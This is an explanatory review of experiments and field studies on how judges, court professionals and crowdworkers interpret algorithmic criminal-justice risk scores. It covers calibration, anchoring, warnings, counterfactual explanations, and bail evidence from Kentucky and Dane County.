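The improvements also overstate the tool's effect. The absolute-scale group's average AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67 with the tool's help, but crowdworkers in the second-round control group, who never saw a prediction, averaged 0.65. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first answer. The control group had only 17 people, so the difference could also be due to chance.

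### Good rankings, poor probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of a person's estimates. Someone who doubled every probability would have the same AUC, so AUC cannot detect the misreadings of scale that mapping disclosure is meant to correct. The Brier score is more useful for that. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), and lower is better.

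Of the 11 people being assessed, 27% reoffended. A participant who answered 27% for all of them would have had a Brier score of 0.198 (lower is better). Crowdworkers using the absolute scale in the second round scored 0.265 alone and 0.240 with the tool's help. Among all the groups using that scale, only the criminology students and the first group of justice professionals did better than 0.198 after seeing the tool's predictions.

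The researchers had chosen the cases so that the reoffending rate would be close to the real one in Catalonia. Telling participants that rate could therefore have helped most of them more than the tool's 11 separate predictions did, even if they had ignored everything else about the cases. This is a calculation from the published scores, since nobody in the experiment was told the rate. But it suggests that an observed rate may be useful even to people who already see a percentage.

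The question shown to participants in the earlier rounds was also misleading. It was about the chance of an arrest for any new crime, but the tool predicted a return to prison for a violent offence. The third round corrected the wording, but crowdworkers' accuracy barely changed. They may have been judging how dangerous a person seemed in general rather than estimating the probability of the event in the question.

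### Who revised, and how

Domain experts revised their estimates in 37% of cases, crowdworkers in 26% and data scientists in 13%. Crowdworkers revised about as often on the absolute scale (27%) as on the relative one (25%). These figures count revisions of any size, so they do not measure how much people changed their estimates.

In group discussions afterwards, data scientists said that when they disagreed with the tool, they moved their estimate halfway towards the tool's. Some domain experts did the same, but they kept their first answer when they felt confident in it. The two groups also disagreed about what counted as high risk. Domain experts considered any risk above 30% high, while some data scientists did not think even 50% was high.

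Professionals who use RisCanvi described another way of dealing with a score they disagree with. When filling in the form, they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a low value on another so that the result matches their own view of the prisoner. An assessor who knows how answers become scores can therefore produce the score she wants. If her decision then matches the score, she isn't relying on it, because she chose it herself. Assessors could do the same with cut points if they knew that one more point would move a prisoner from medium to high.

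### A percentage with its meaning explained

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) studied 531 American crowdworkers, who knew more about the scale than the participants in the other experiments. Each crowdworker read descriptions of 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania and estimated each person's chance of being arrested again within three years. For most cases, they also saw a tool's prediction as a percentage.

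The instructions used a plot to explain that the tool was well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of people with a prediction of 30% are rearrested. Participants therefore had almost the same information as someone who sees the observed rate for each score. All of them received this explanation, so the experiment cannot measure its effect.

About half of them estimated the risk, saw the tool's percentage and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved 37% of the way to the tool's figure, excluding cases where their first estimate was already within five points of it. The Pennsylvania court professionals surveyed by Ruback and colleagues also moved less than halfway in the cases where their average estimates changed significantly. Both groups gave more weight to their own first estimates even though they knew roughly what the tool's number meant.

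Participants in this experiment would have done better to follow the tool. It used every fact they could see and some they could not, and its yes-or-no predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 57.6% for participants who revised their answers. A judge who has heard evidence the tool lacks might have better reason not to follow it.

### Predicting rearrest at a risk below 50%

Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability of rearrest in every case and to say whether they thought the person had been rearrested. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy on both answers. To earn the most, they should have answered yes to the second question when they thought the probability was above 50% and no when they thought it was below.

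Participants' predictions often did not match their own probability estimates. When shown the tool's prediction, they predicted a rearrest in 26% of the cases where they estimated its probability at below 50%. This share rose to 44% for estimates between 40% and 49%. They predicted no rearrest in only 9% of the cases where their estimate was above 50%.

Only 172 of the 531 participants always answered yes above 50% and no below it. Most of the others did not consistently use a lower threshold either. For example, a participant might answer yes for someone at 35% and no for someone at 45%.

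Some participants may not have worked out that 50% was the most profitable threshold. Others may have thought it worse to miss a future offender than to suspect someone wrongly, despite the bonus. Carelessness probably contributed too, since the mismatch was more common in quick answers and the median time per case was ten seconds. But the main results were similar after the researchers removed the fastest answers.

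A judge with an accurate estimate may therefore still decide inconsistently. Suppose an observed rate lowers her estimate from 60% to 45%. With a steady threshold of 50%, she would no longer treat the person as a likely offender, but if she behaves like these participants, she may still do that almost half the time. Judges may be more consistent than crowdworkers because they have more practice at applying a standard, but the experiment did not include any judges.

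The tool also has much less effect on yes-or-no answers. Participants who answered before seeing the tool's percentage changed 10.2% of these predictions after seeing it. Agreement with the tool, counting any figure above 50% as a yes, rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. Together, these results imply that about 7% of all predictions moved into agreement and about 3% moved out of it. A participant who sees a figure of 45% and thinks it sounds high might change from no to yes, even though 45% means that rearrest is less likely than not.

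Showing a verdict instead of a percentage might prevent this. Fogliato and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in which participants saw only the tool's yes-or-no prediction and, when they changed their minds, tended to switch to match it. A verdict is easier to follow, but it means the tool's designer sets the risk threshold instead of the judge.

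### Why one experiment found anchoring and the other did not

Participants who saw the tool's percentage next to the description from the start gave estimates farther from the tool's than those who had already committed themselves to an answer. If they had anchored on the percentage, their estimates should have been closer to it.

| When participants gave the estimate | Average distance from the tool's figure |
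|---|---|
| Before seeing it | 18.8 points |
| With the figure visible from the start | 16.1 points |
| After answering alone, then seeing it | 13.3 points |

Fogliato and colleagues therefore report that participants did not anchor. This seems to contradict Vaccaro, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Vaccaro gave two groups different scores for the same defendant and measured how far their ratings diverged. Fogliato and colleagues gave both groups the same true score and varied only when they saw it. Their result shows that seeing the score first did not increase its influence. The score could still have influenced both groups, and the table suggests it did, because after seeing it both were closer to it than people who had not yet seen it.

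Both findings can be true, because a score can move people's estimates towards it, as in Vaccaro's experiment, and move them more strongly once they have written down their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who see the score from the start may feel they have to show independent judgement, while people who have already answered alone have shown it and are more comfortable accepting help.

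The experiments also differed in what people knew about the scale. Vaccaro's participants had no explanation of the score, while Fogliato's knew that the percentages were calibrated. Nobody has given false scores to people who understand the scale, so it is unclear whether the explanation protected people from anchoring. Knowing the observed rearrest rate for each score might not help them much, because the rate for people with an 8 doesn't show that a particular defendant should have had a 5. To discover that, a judge would need to see how the tool turned the facts of the case into a score.

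The results on race also differ. Vaccaro found that scores shifted predictions in favour of white defendants, while Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in two 2019 studies that a tool's prediction raised people's estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect but did not find it.

### Following the tool in the right cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found an advantage in answering first. They separated two mistakes that ordinary accuracy figures combine. One, which they call reliance loss, is following the tool too often or too rarely overall. The other, discrimination loss, is following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases.

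Suppose a judge and a tool disagree in ten cases, and the tool is right in six of them. An ideal judge would follow the tool in exactly those six and be right in all ten. A judge who follows it in only two cases can be right in at most six, even if she chooses those two perfectly, so she makes at least four errors because she relies on the tool too little. Another judge follows the tool in six cases, the ideal number, but it is wrong in two of them, and she rejects it in two cases where it is right. She is also right in six cases, but all four of her errors come from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the tool.

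Guo and colleagues found that participants who answered before seeing the score had a smaller reliance loss, for both the probabilities and the yes-or-no predictions. Their discrimination loss was slightly larger. Answering first brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance but did not make them better at recognising when the tool was likely to be right. In the original comparison, the two groups had almost identical accuracy, 57.6% and 57.4%.

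This method calls for caution for two reasons. First, it treats every decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the tool's, but people who give a probability often settle somewhere between the two, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Second, it depends on knowing what each person would have answered alone. Participants who saw the score from the start never recorded such an answer for those cases, so the analysis has to use a substitute.

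Telling people that a tool is good or bad in general can change how often they follow it, but it doesn't help them choose which cases to follow it in. For that, they need to know how the tool's scores relate to actual outcomes, and observed rates for each score provide this information. If half the people with a 6 are rearrested and 90% of those with a 10 are, a judge has much more reason to replace her own yes-or-no prediction with the tool's when the score is 10 than when it is 6.

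Guo and colleagues offer indirect evidence from an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with AI help. People who were told how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap highlighting the words behind its prediction, while their reliance loss was similar. The experiment gave one accuracy figure for all reviews, and spotting fake reviews is very different from setting bail, so the result only weakly suggests that observed rates would help a court.

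### When a score changes what people weigh

Besides estimating risk, a judge must decide how much it should count. Among people sentenced for drug offences in the Pennsylvania data, 68% of those charged with felonies were incarcerated, compared with 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rearrest rates (47% and 45%). Fogliato and colleagues conclude that better predictions would not necessarily change sentences, because judges also respond to how serious the crime is.

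Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*, found that a risk assessment can change how people act on a given level of perceived risk, as well as the level they perceive. They asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans, with or without a risk assessment. In the pretrial cases, people who saw the assessment became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. In the loan cases, they became more averse to risk.

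The two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose a judge with a decision threshold of 50% thinks a defendant has a 45% chance of a new arrest and plans to release him. She then reads in the report that the observed rearrest rate for people with his score is 40%. Her estimate falls, so she has more reason to release him.

But the figure may also draw her attention to the crime he might commit. If she now treats a new crime as twice as bad as a needless detention, her threshold for detaining him falls from 50% to 33%. She had planned to release him when she estimated his risk at 45%, but she now detains him even though her estimate has become more accurate and fallen to 40%.

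A clearer score could strengthen this effect. Because "medium" is vague, a judge can more easily consider everything else raised at the hearing, such as the defendant's job or who will look after his children. A statement like "40% of people with this score had a new arrest" is precise and easy to cite in a written decision, and no comparable number exists for the harm of losing a job. A judge who worries about blame may also find it harder to release someone after reading an official risk figure.

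Explaining the categories could equally weaken the effect. A judge who had overestimated the risk behind "high" might stop treating it as the main issue in the case once she learned that the rate was 30%. Green and Chen compared people who had a risk assessment with people who had none, so their experiment cannot show which effect would be larger when a court that already uses a tool begins to explain its categories.

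Their participants were also laypeople making simulated decisions. A judge who has set bail for years may have firmer views about the harm of detention, and the law specifies which considerations count. She also faces consequences that crowdworkers don't, including public criticism if someone she released commits a serious crime.

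## Experiments on warnings, scoring details and explanations

Courts can warn judges that a risk assessment tool may be wrong, list the points behind a score, give a range instead of a single probability, or describe what would have changed the recommendation. They can do all of this without telling judges how often people with that score reoffend. Researchers have tested all four measures on former jurors or court professionals. If these measures change decisions as little as showing observed reoffending rates seems to, the cause may be how people use tools in general rather than how well they understand the risk categories.

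### The warnings required in Wisconsin

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a trial judge could consider a COMPAS assessment at sentencing even though neither the court nor the defendant could see how the company calculated the scores. It ruled that the scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it ordered every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry five warnings. The *Harvard Law Review* lists them in its comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*:

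1. The company treats its method as a trade secret, so it does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
2. The scores rely on group data and cannot identify specific high-risk individuals.
3. The tool relies on a national sample, and nobody has cross-validated it on a Wisconsin population.
4. Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
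5. Its developers designed it to help the prison department make decisions after sentencing.

None of the warnings gives a cut point or an observed rate. According to the copy of the opinion at FindLaw, Loomis's report showed three bars on a scale from 1 to 10 and rated him a high risk on all three. A judge who read the warnings alongside those bars would have reasons to doubt the "high" label, but would still not know what share of people who receive it reoffend. The third warning suggests that the court had no Wisconsin rates to disclose.

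The *Harvard Law Review* predicted that the warnings would not work, mainly because they encourage judges to discount the score without indicating by how much. A judge who detains defendants when she estimates their risk at above 50%, and who takes "high" to mean 70%, might lower her estimate to 65% or to 45% after reading the warnings. Only the drop to 45% would change her decision. The *Review* added that judges are under pressure to use such tools, because professional bodies and some state laws endorse them, and that a score can act as an anchor even when a judge knows its weaknesses.

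### Testing the warnings on former jurors

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. They used fifty past cases and knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine prediction, estimated the likelihood of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, participants also decided before seeing the prediction.

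The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions, according to a summary by the research network Max Planck Law. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The researchers then tried several variations.

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Information about the low accuracy of machine predictions added | Essentially the same |
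| No decision before seeing the prediction | Bail decisions still did not change |
| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | Essentially the same |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | A small effect, only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice significantly less |

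The plain-language result makes it unlikely that participants ignored the original warnings only because they were hard to read. The accuracy result is more relevant to mapping disclosure, because participants received evidence about the tool's performance instead of a vague reason for doubt. But a tool's overall accuracy doesn't show the observed reoffending rate for each score. Someone who learns that COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, as it was in Vaccaro's sample, still can't tell whether 40% or 80% of people with a score of 8 reoffend. The accuracy result also weakens the suggestion from Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment that a general accuracy figure helps people decide when to follow an AI.

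The strong graphical warnings did change behaviour, but they made participants less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this is a discrimination loss. In an invented example, a juror and a tool disagree in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 60 of them. The juror follows the tool in 50 cases, and it is right in 30 of those. She is therefore right in 50 cases, correctly following the tool in 30 and correctly rejecting it in 20. A warning then gives her a reason to trust the tool less but doesn't show her where it is weak, and she rejects its advice in ten more cases. If the tool was right in all ten, she is now right in only 40.

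The bail decisions may have stayed the same partly because the tool had little influence on them to begin with. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases. If the tool had the same influence here, a warning that removed it completely would have changed about seven decisions in 100. Warnings could matter more in a court where judges follow a tool closely.

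The court in *Loomis* wrote its warnings for judges at sentencing, whereas the participants in this experiment were laypeople deciding on bail. Judges know more about how to treat doubtful evidence, but they would also see the same five paragraphs in every report and might stop reading them. Vaccaro's shorter disclaimer, based on the fourth warning alone, did not significantly change laypeople's accuracy either.

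### Showing how the points add up

The first Wisconsin warning is about secrecy. Ruback and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which court professionals can see how a tool calculates each score. They randomly gave their 200 practitioners in Pennsylvania one of three amounts of scoring detail. The table uses their example of a man who scored 10 out of 14.

| Version | What participants saw |
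|---|---|
| Score only | The total of 10 |
| Partial detail | The total and the points he received: 4 for having 13 or more prior arrests, and 1 each for being male, being aged 30 to 49, a semi-urban county, a prior property arrest, a prior drug arrest and a current property conviction |
| Full detail | The same, plus the points available for each factor, such as 3 for being under 24 and 2 for an urban county |

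Every version also included the observed rearrest rate for each score and a note that the state's sentencing commission had defined scores of 0 to 4 as low risk. The tool did not yet have a full set of categories, but this note gave all participants one cut point. The versions differed only in scoring detail, not in what they disclosed about how scores map to risk categories.

Full detail could help a judge who disagrees with part of the formula. If she thought it unfair to count the man's county, she could subtract that point and look up the rate for a score of 9, which was 61% instead of 69%. The correction would be rough, because the rate for a 9 comes from people whose counties also counted towards their scores. The commission later removed the county from the scale.

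The amount of scoring detail made no significant difference to practitioners' risk estimates, but Ruback and colleagues acknowledge that low statistical power may be the reason. With about 67 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of roughly eight to eleven percentage points or more between two groups' final estimates. The score and rates together had shifted the average estimate by only about four points, so scoring detail would have needed at least twice that effect to be reliably detected.

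Average estimates differed between participants shown a table of rates and those shown a bar graph only in the two burglary cases, by about three points and in opposite directions. Chance is the most likely explanation, because these averages include estimates that participants made before they saw either format.

In the second drug case, participants' estimates stayed far above the observed rate, even though the person's score of 4 was within the range that the commission had defined as low risk. Some participants may have rejected the tool's estimate, and others may have thought that a category should not count as low risk if a quarter of the people at its upper end are rearrested. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reactions.

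Participants nevertheless wanted more information. When they compared all six combinations of detail and format, they ranked full detail with a graph highest and the score alone with a table lowest. Their satisfaction averaged about 3.5 out of 5 with full detail and 2.5 with the score alone, and they rated full detail easier to understand. In later focus groups, practitioners in all four counties agreed that courts should present the full information. Most wanted the scale to be just one more piece of information at sentencing, partly because they worried that biased arrest practices had affected the data.

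A preference for detail is weak evidence that detail improves decisions, but detail may have benefits that risk estimates do not capture. For example, a defence lawyer who sees the points can notice that a report counts an arrest that never happened. Ruback and colleagues did not plant any errors in the scores, so they could not test this.

All six people had actually been sentenced to state prison, but many participants did not choose prison for them. Ruback and colleagues suggest that risk information does not necessarily make punishment harsher, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because no group chose sentences before seeing the score.

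### One probability or a range

An observed rate is an estimate, so a court might print a range to keep the rate from seeming too exact. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, compared ranges with single figures in a study of 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each read about a defendant whose risk level came with a probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range of 30–50%. The researchers also varied whether the offence was violent.

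The probability format did not affect release decisions, whether or not the offence was violent. Participants said whether they would release the defendant on a promise to return or on bond, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to release the defendant.

A range of 30–50% had much the same effect as 40%, which is unsurprising because a careful reader would treat the two similarly. The lack of a clear difference between 30% and 50% matters more. People with a threshold of 40% should have released the defendant at 30% but not at 50%, while people with a threshold of 60% would have released the defendant at both. The result could therefore mean either that participants ignored the figure or that few of them had a threshold between 30% and 50%.

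The study could also have missed a fairly large effect, because with about 75 people for each probability, it could reliably detect only differences in release rates of about 20 percentage points or more. Defence lawyers were the largest group, and they have a professional reason to recommend release whatever the probability is. The result might be different for judges alone.

In early results presented in *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, Rodriguez found that participants explaining their decisions most often mentioned the facts of the case, followed by their appraisal of risk. They also mentioned the defendant's stability in the community and criminal history, but rarely the actual probability. In the final study, Rodriguez and colleagues found that participants either interpreted the probability subjectively or made up their own criteria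 for risk.

A percentage therefore removes only some of the ambiguity of a label. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 40% chance of a new arrest and still disagree about whether this is high, as the experts in the Catalan study did about 30% and 50%. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend more training in how to interpret risk information. Training could teach judges which outcome and period the 40% refers to, but it could not settle how much risk justifies detention.

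The wording of a probability may also matter less to court professionals than it did to the clinicians in earlier experiments. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts a case that presented the risk either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, and either as a probability or as a frequency. A University of Virginia page on the study, *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, reports that neither the framing nor the format affected their release recommendations. This weakens the concern that courts could increase detention by printing a rearrest rate instead of a success rate, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

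Participants were more likely to recommend conditions of release for White defendants when the risk was high than when it was low. For Black defendants, the risk level made no significant difference to the conditions they recommended. An average across all defendants could therefore hide differences in how people use the same risk information depending on the defendant's race.

### Telling judges what would have changed the recommendation

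A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have changed a tool's output. For the 24-year-old with two scores of 4 under the Dane County grid, it might read, "With one more missed hearing in the past two years, the recommendation would have been cash bail." This discloses part of the mapping by showing that he is close to a cutoff, but it does not give the observed rate on either side.

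Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, studied how eight sitting judges used such explanations. The judges worked in districts in two American states that use the PSA. The researchers based their fictional defendants on records from an Iowa county and searched for every change to a single risk factor that would alter the recommendation. Each judge read a defendant's charge, risk factors, scores and recommended release conditions, and made a decision while thinking aloud. The judge then saw the explanations and could revise the decision.

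At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. When one explanation reduced missed hearings from two to one, a judge asked whether the defendant now had only one. Others wanted to know more about a hypothetical pending charge. When the report listed some changes that would make the recommendation stricter and others that would make it more lenient, judges could not see how both could be true. In a real case, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction the person did not have.

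Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the person in front of them as that person actually was. After the first four interviews, the researchers gave the remaining four judges a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but they reacted the same way when they reached the cases.

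Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may be the cause. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they do not normally ask how they would treat a defendant with a different criminal record. The explanations were meant to show how sensitive the tool was, but judges read them as statements about the defendant.

Their refusal was partly reasonable, because being close to a cutoff does not make a defendant more or less dangerous. But near a cutoff, a single minor fact may account for the difference between two recommendations. One judge said a large jump after one small change would raise doubts about the tool's calculations. The same judge could imagine using an explanation to decide which facts to ask about at a hearing, such as the reasons for an old missed appearance.

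Stating the cut points directly might avoid the confusion. A judge who reads "His score is 4, and the grid recommends cash bail at 5 or above" can see how close the defendant is to the cutoff without having to imagine a hypothetical version of him. Nobody has tested whether judges would use this information. These interviews also had no comparison group, and judges had already announced a decision before they saw the explanations, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

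In the interviews, the judges also said that when they used the PSA without explanations, they generally paid more attention to the charge and the risk factors than to the scores. One said of the recommendations, "I never look at these". Another readily accepted a recommendation when the score was 1 or 6 but checked the individual factors when it was 3, 4 or 5. Judges may understate a tool's influence, either because they don't notice it or because they want to protect their independence.

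One judge seems to have misunderstood the scale, objecting that a young defendant with no criminal history received a score of 2 for new criminal activity when he faced only one charge. The score does not count charges, and being 22 or younger adds two points, which is enough to produce a 2. This judge already used the PSA at work, so publishing a tool's scoring rules evidently does not ensure that its users know them. A short note on what the number meant might have corrected the mistake, even if it left the release decision unchanged.

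### What European law will require

In the European Union, providers of some risk assessment tools will have a legal duty to inform the people who use them. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of reoffending are high-risk, although simple hand-scored checklists may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and help users interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard its output. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this type of system, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on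 AI Enters Into Force". Neither article explicitly mentions cut points or observed rates for each category, so regulators and courts may have to decide whether a general accuracy figure is enough to help a judge interpret the word "high".

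## Evidence from working courts and child protection agencies

Studies of working courts and agencies cover decisions with real consequences, unlike the experiments so far, in which people decided invented or long-closed cases. No court or agency appears to have tested mapping disclosure on live cases, but a change in Kentucky's bail law lets researchers separate the effect of a category from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. Two child protection tools come closer to disclosure, because their screens showed a probability for each score.

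### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. A court officer describes the arrest and the defendant, and the judge decides within a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used a 12-question checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Scores of 0 to 5 were low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the category but not the score.

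*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a change in state law and records of about 131,000 bail decisions to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk category it was based on. Starting in June 2011, the law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving an officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The risk assessment's questions, points and cut points stayed the same.

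Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional, so part of the rise may have come from judges considering the category.

Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut points:

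1. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to waive money bail just below the "high" cut point than just above it. This gap combines the recommendation, the difference between hearing "moderate" and hearing "high", and a difference in records, because people just above the line more often had a felony conviction.
2. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points. No recommendation existed then, so it reflects only the labels and the records.
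3. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
4. That figure is too high if some judges never heard the category before the law. At the cut point between low and moderate, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio suggests that judges had been using the category in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

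Judges waived money bail for only 16% of people with a score of 14, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases. The figures from before the law are imprecise because they cover less than three months.

Judges kept a good deal of independence even after the law took effect, requiring money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

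### The effect of the label alone

The gap between low and moderate is the most relevant result for how scores are mapped to categories. After the law took effect, defendants scoring just below the 6-point cutoff were 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, although the two groups had nearly the same scores and the same recommendation. The most likely cause is that judges heard "low" for one group and "moderate" for the other.

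A pending charge adds 7 points on this checklist, so everyone who has one is rated at least moderate, and nobody with a score of 6 can have one. Judges treated people with a 6 much like people with a 13, which suggests that pending charges are probably not another cause.

Judges became less lenient as the score rose from 0 to 5 within the low category, but the score made little difference to bail within the moderate category. Albright's explanation is that a judge can quickly recognise a clean record without a score, whereas discussing a defendant with several risk factors takes longer, which makes it harder to tell a 6 from a 13.

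These judges acted much like the judge in the invented court who saw only "medium" and treated all 300 people as average. If the officer had said "6, moderate; moderate covers 6 to 13", the judge would have known that the defendant was one point from low. Telling judges the score and range might have reduced the jump at the cut point and made bail depend more on the score within the category. This would probably have helped people with a 6 and might have hurt people with a 13.

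### Why judges followed the recommendation

Albright proposes that a recommendation to release reduces the blame a judge faces if someone she released commits a crime, because she can share that blame with the legislature that made the recommendation. In Albright's model, a judge who requires money bail isn't blamed for what the defendant does next, but she is worse off if he stays in jail because he can't pay.

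With invented numbers, suppose that requiring money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge counts each detention as a harm of 1 and the blame for a crime after a lenient decision as a harm of 5. The average harm is then 0.5 for money bail and 5 times the defendant's risk for leniency, so she waives money bail when the risk is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 2.5, she waives it when the risk is below 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

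A judge could use an observed rate to correct that estimate if it were wrong, but could not learn from it who will take the blame. Disclosing the mapping might therefore leave the recommendation's effect unchanged. It could also create a new source of blame, since critics could quote a printed rate of 55% against a judge who released the person anyway.

In a rival explanation, the mapping from categories to risk levels matters more. A judge who took "moderate" to mean a 50% risk might have reasoned that no legislature would recommend release at that level, and lowered her estimate. The recommendation would then have roughly disclosed what the category meant. Albright's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the recommendation conveys nothing about risk beyond the category.

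One of Albright's checks counts against this explanation, at least for the safest defendants. Judges had little left to learn about the risk posed by people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. They had waived money bail in 66% of these cases, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points. For moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation may have changed both the blame judges could face and their beliefs about risk.

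Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. Albright's results fit these motives as well as they fit concern about liability.

The recommendation of leniency covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff for leniency at a score of 4 instead of 14. In this case an elected body chose the cutoff, a choice that Engel and colleagues say should not fall to a company.

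### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the commissioner, the judicial officer at the first hearing, received a printout of the assessment only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job or family.

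In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used data from the first year to count how often decisions departed from the tool's recommendation. They knew what the tool would have recommended even when the commissioner did not.

| Recommendation and decision | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner ordered a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
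| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner ordered cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All departures | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Commissioners rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations they saw. The printout reduced the overall rate of departures by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true reduction is plausibly between about 2 and 10 points.

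Agreement with a tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. But in Dane County, commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where they had not seen it.

The printout also had almost no effect on the overall use of cash bail, which was 25% without it and 26% with it. Imai and colleagues, who compared averages in early data from the trial, found little overall effect on decisions. The table suggests that the printout had a larger effect on who had to pay cash bail than on how many people did. In interim results, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, also found that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners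 had the printout.

The tool may have settled the decision in a hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, ordering the signature bond.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final results, which cover all 30 months. Among people who scored 5 for new arrest, the printout reduced signature bonds from 58% to 45% and raised cash bail of $500 or less from 19% to 30%. Dane County's grid also starts to recommend cash bail at a score of 5, so this result cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation. Comparing the effects at scores of 4 and 5 would help, because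 a sudden change between them would point to the recommendation.

These changes in bail made no significant difference to new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. In cases with the printout, 28% of defendants committed a new offence, compared with 27% in cases without it. Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County and that bail did little to change behaviour. They estimate that a stricter bail decision would have prevented misconduct by only about 5% of those arrested.

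Disclosing the observed rates behind risk scores can improve decisions by reducing reliance on a tool. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, rates of missed court were similar across the six scores. A commissioner who saw a 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 could not know this, because the printout gave no observed rates. If it had given local rates, she could have seen that a 5 meant only slightly more risk than a 2 and given the score less weight.

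Local rates would still have covered only people who got out of jail, so they might have made high scorers look safer than they were.

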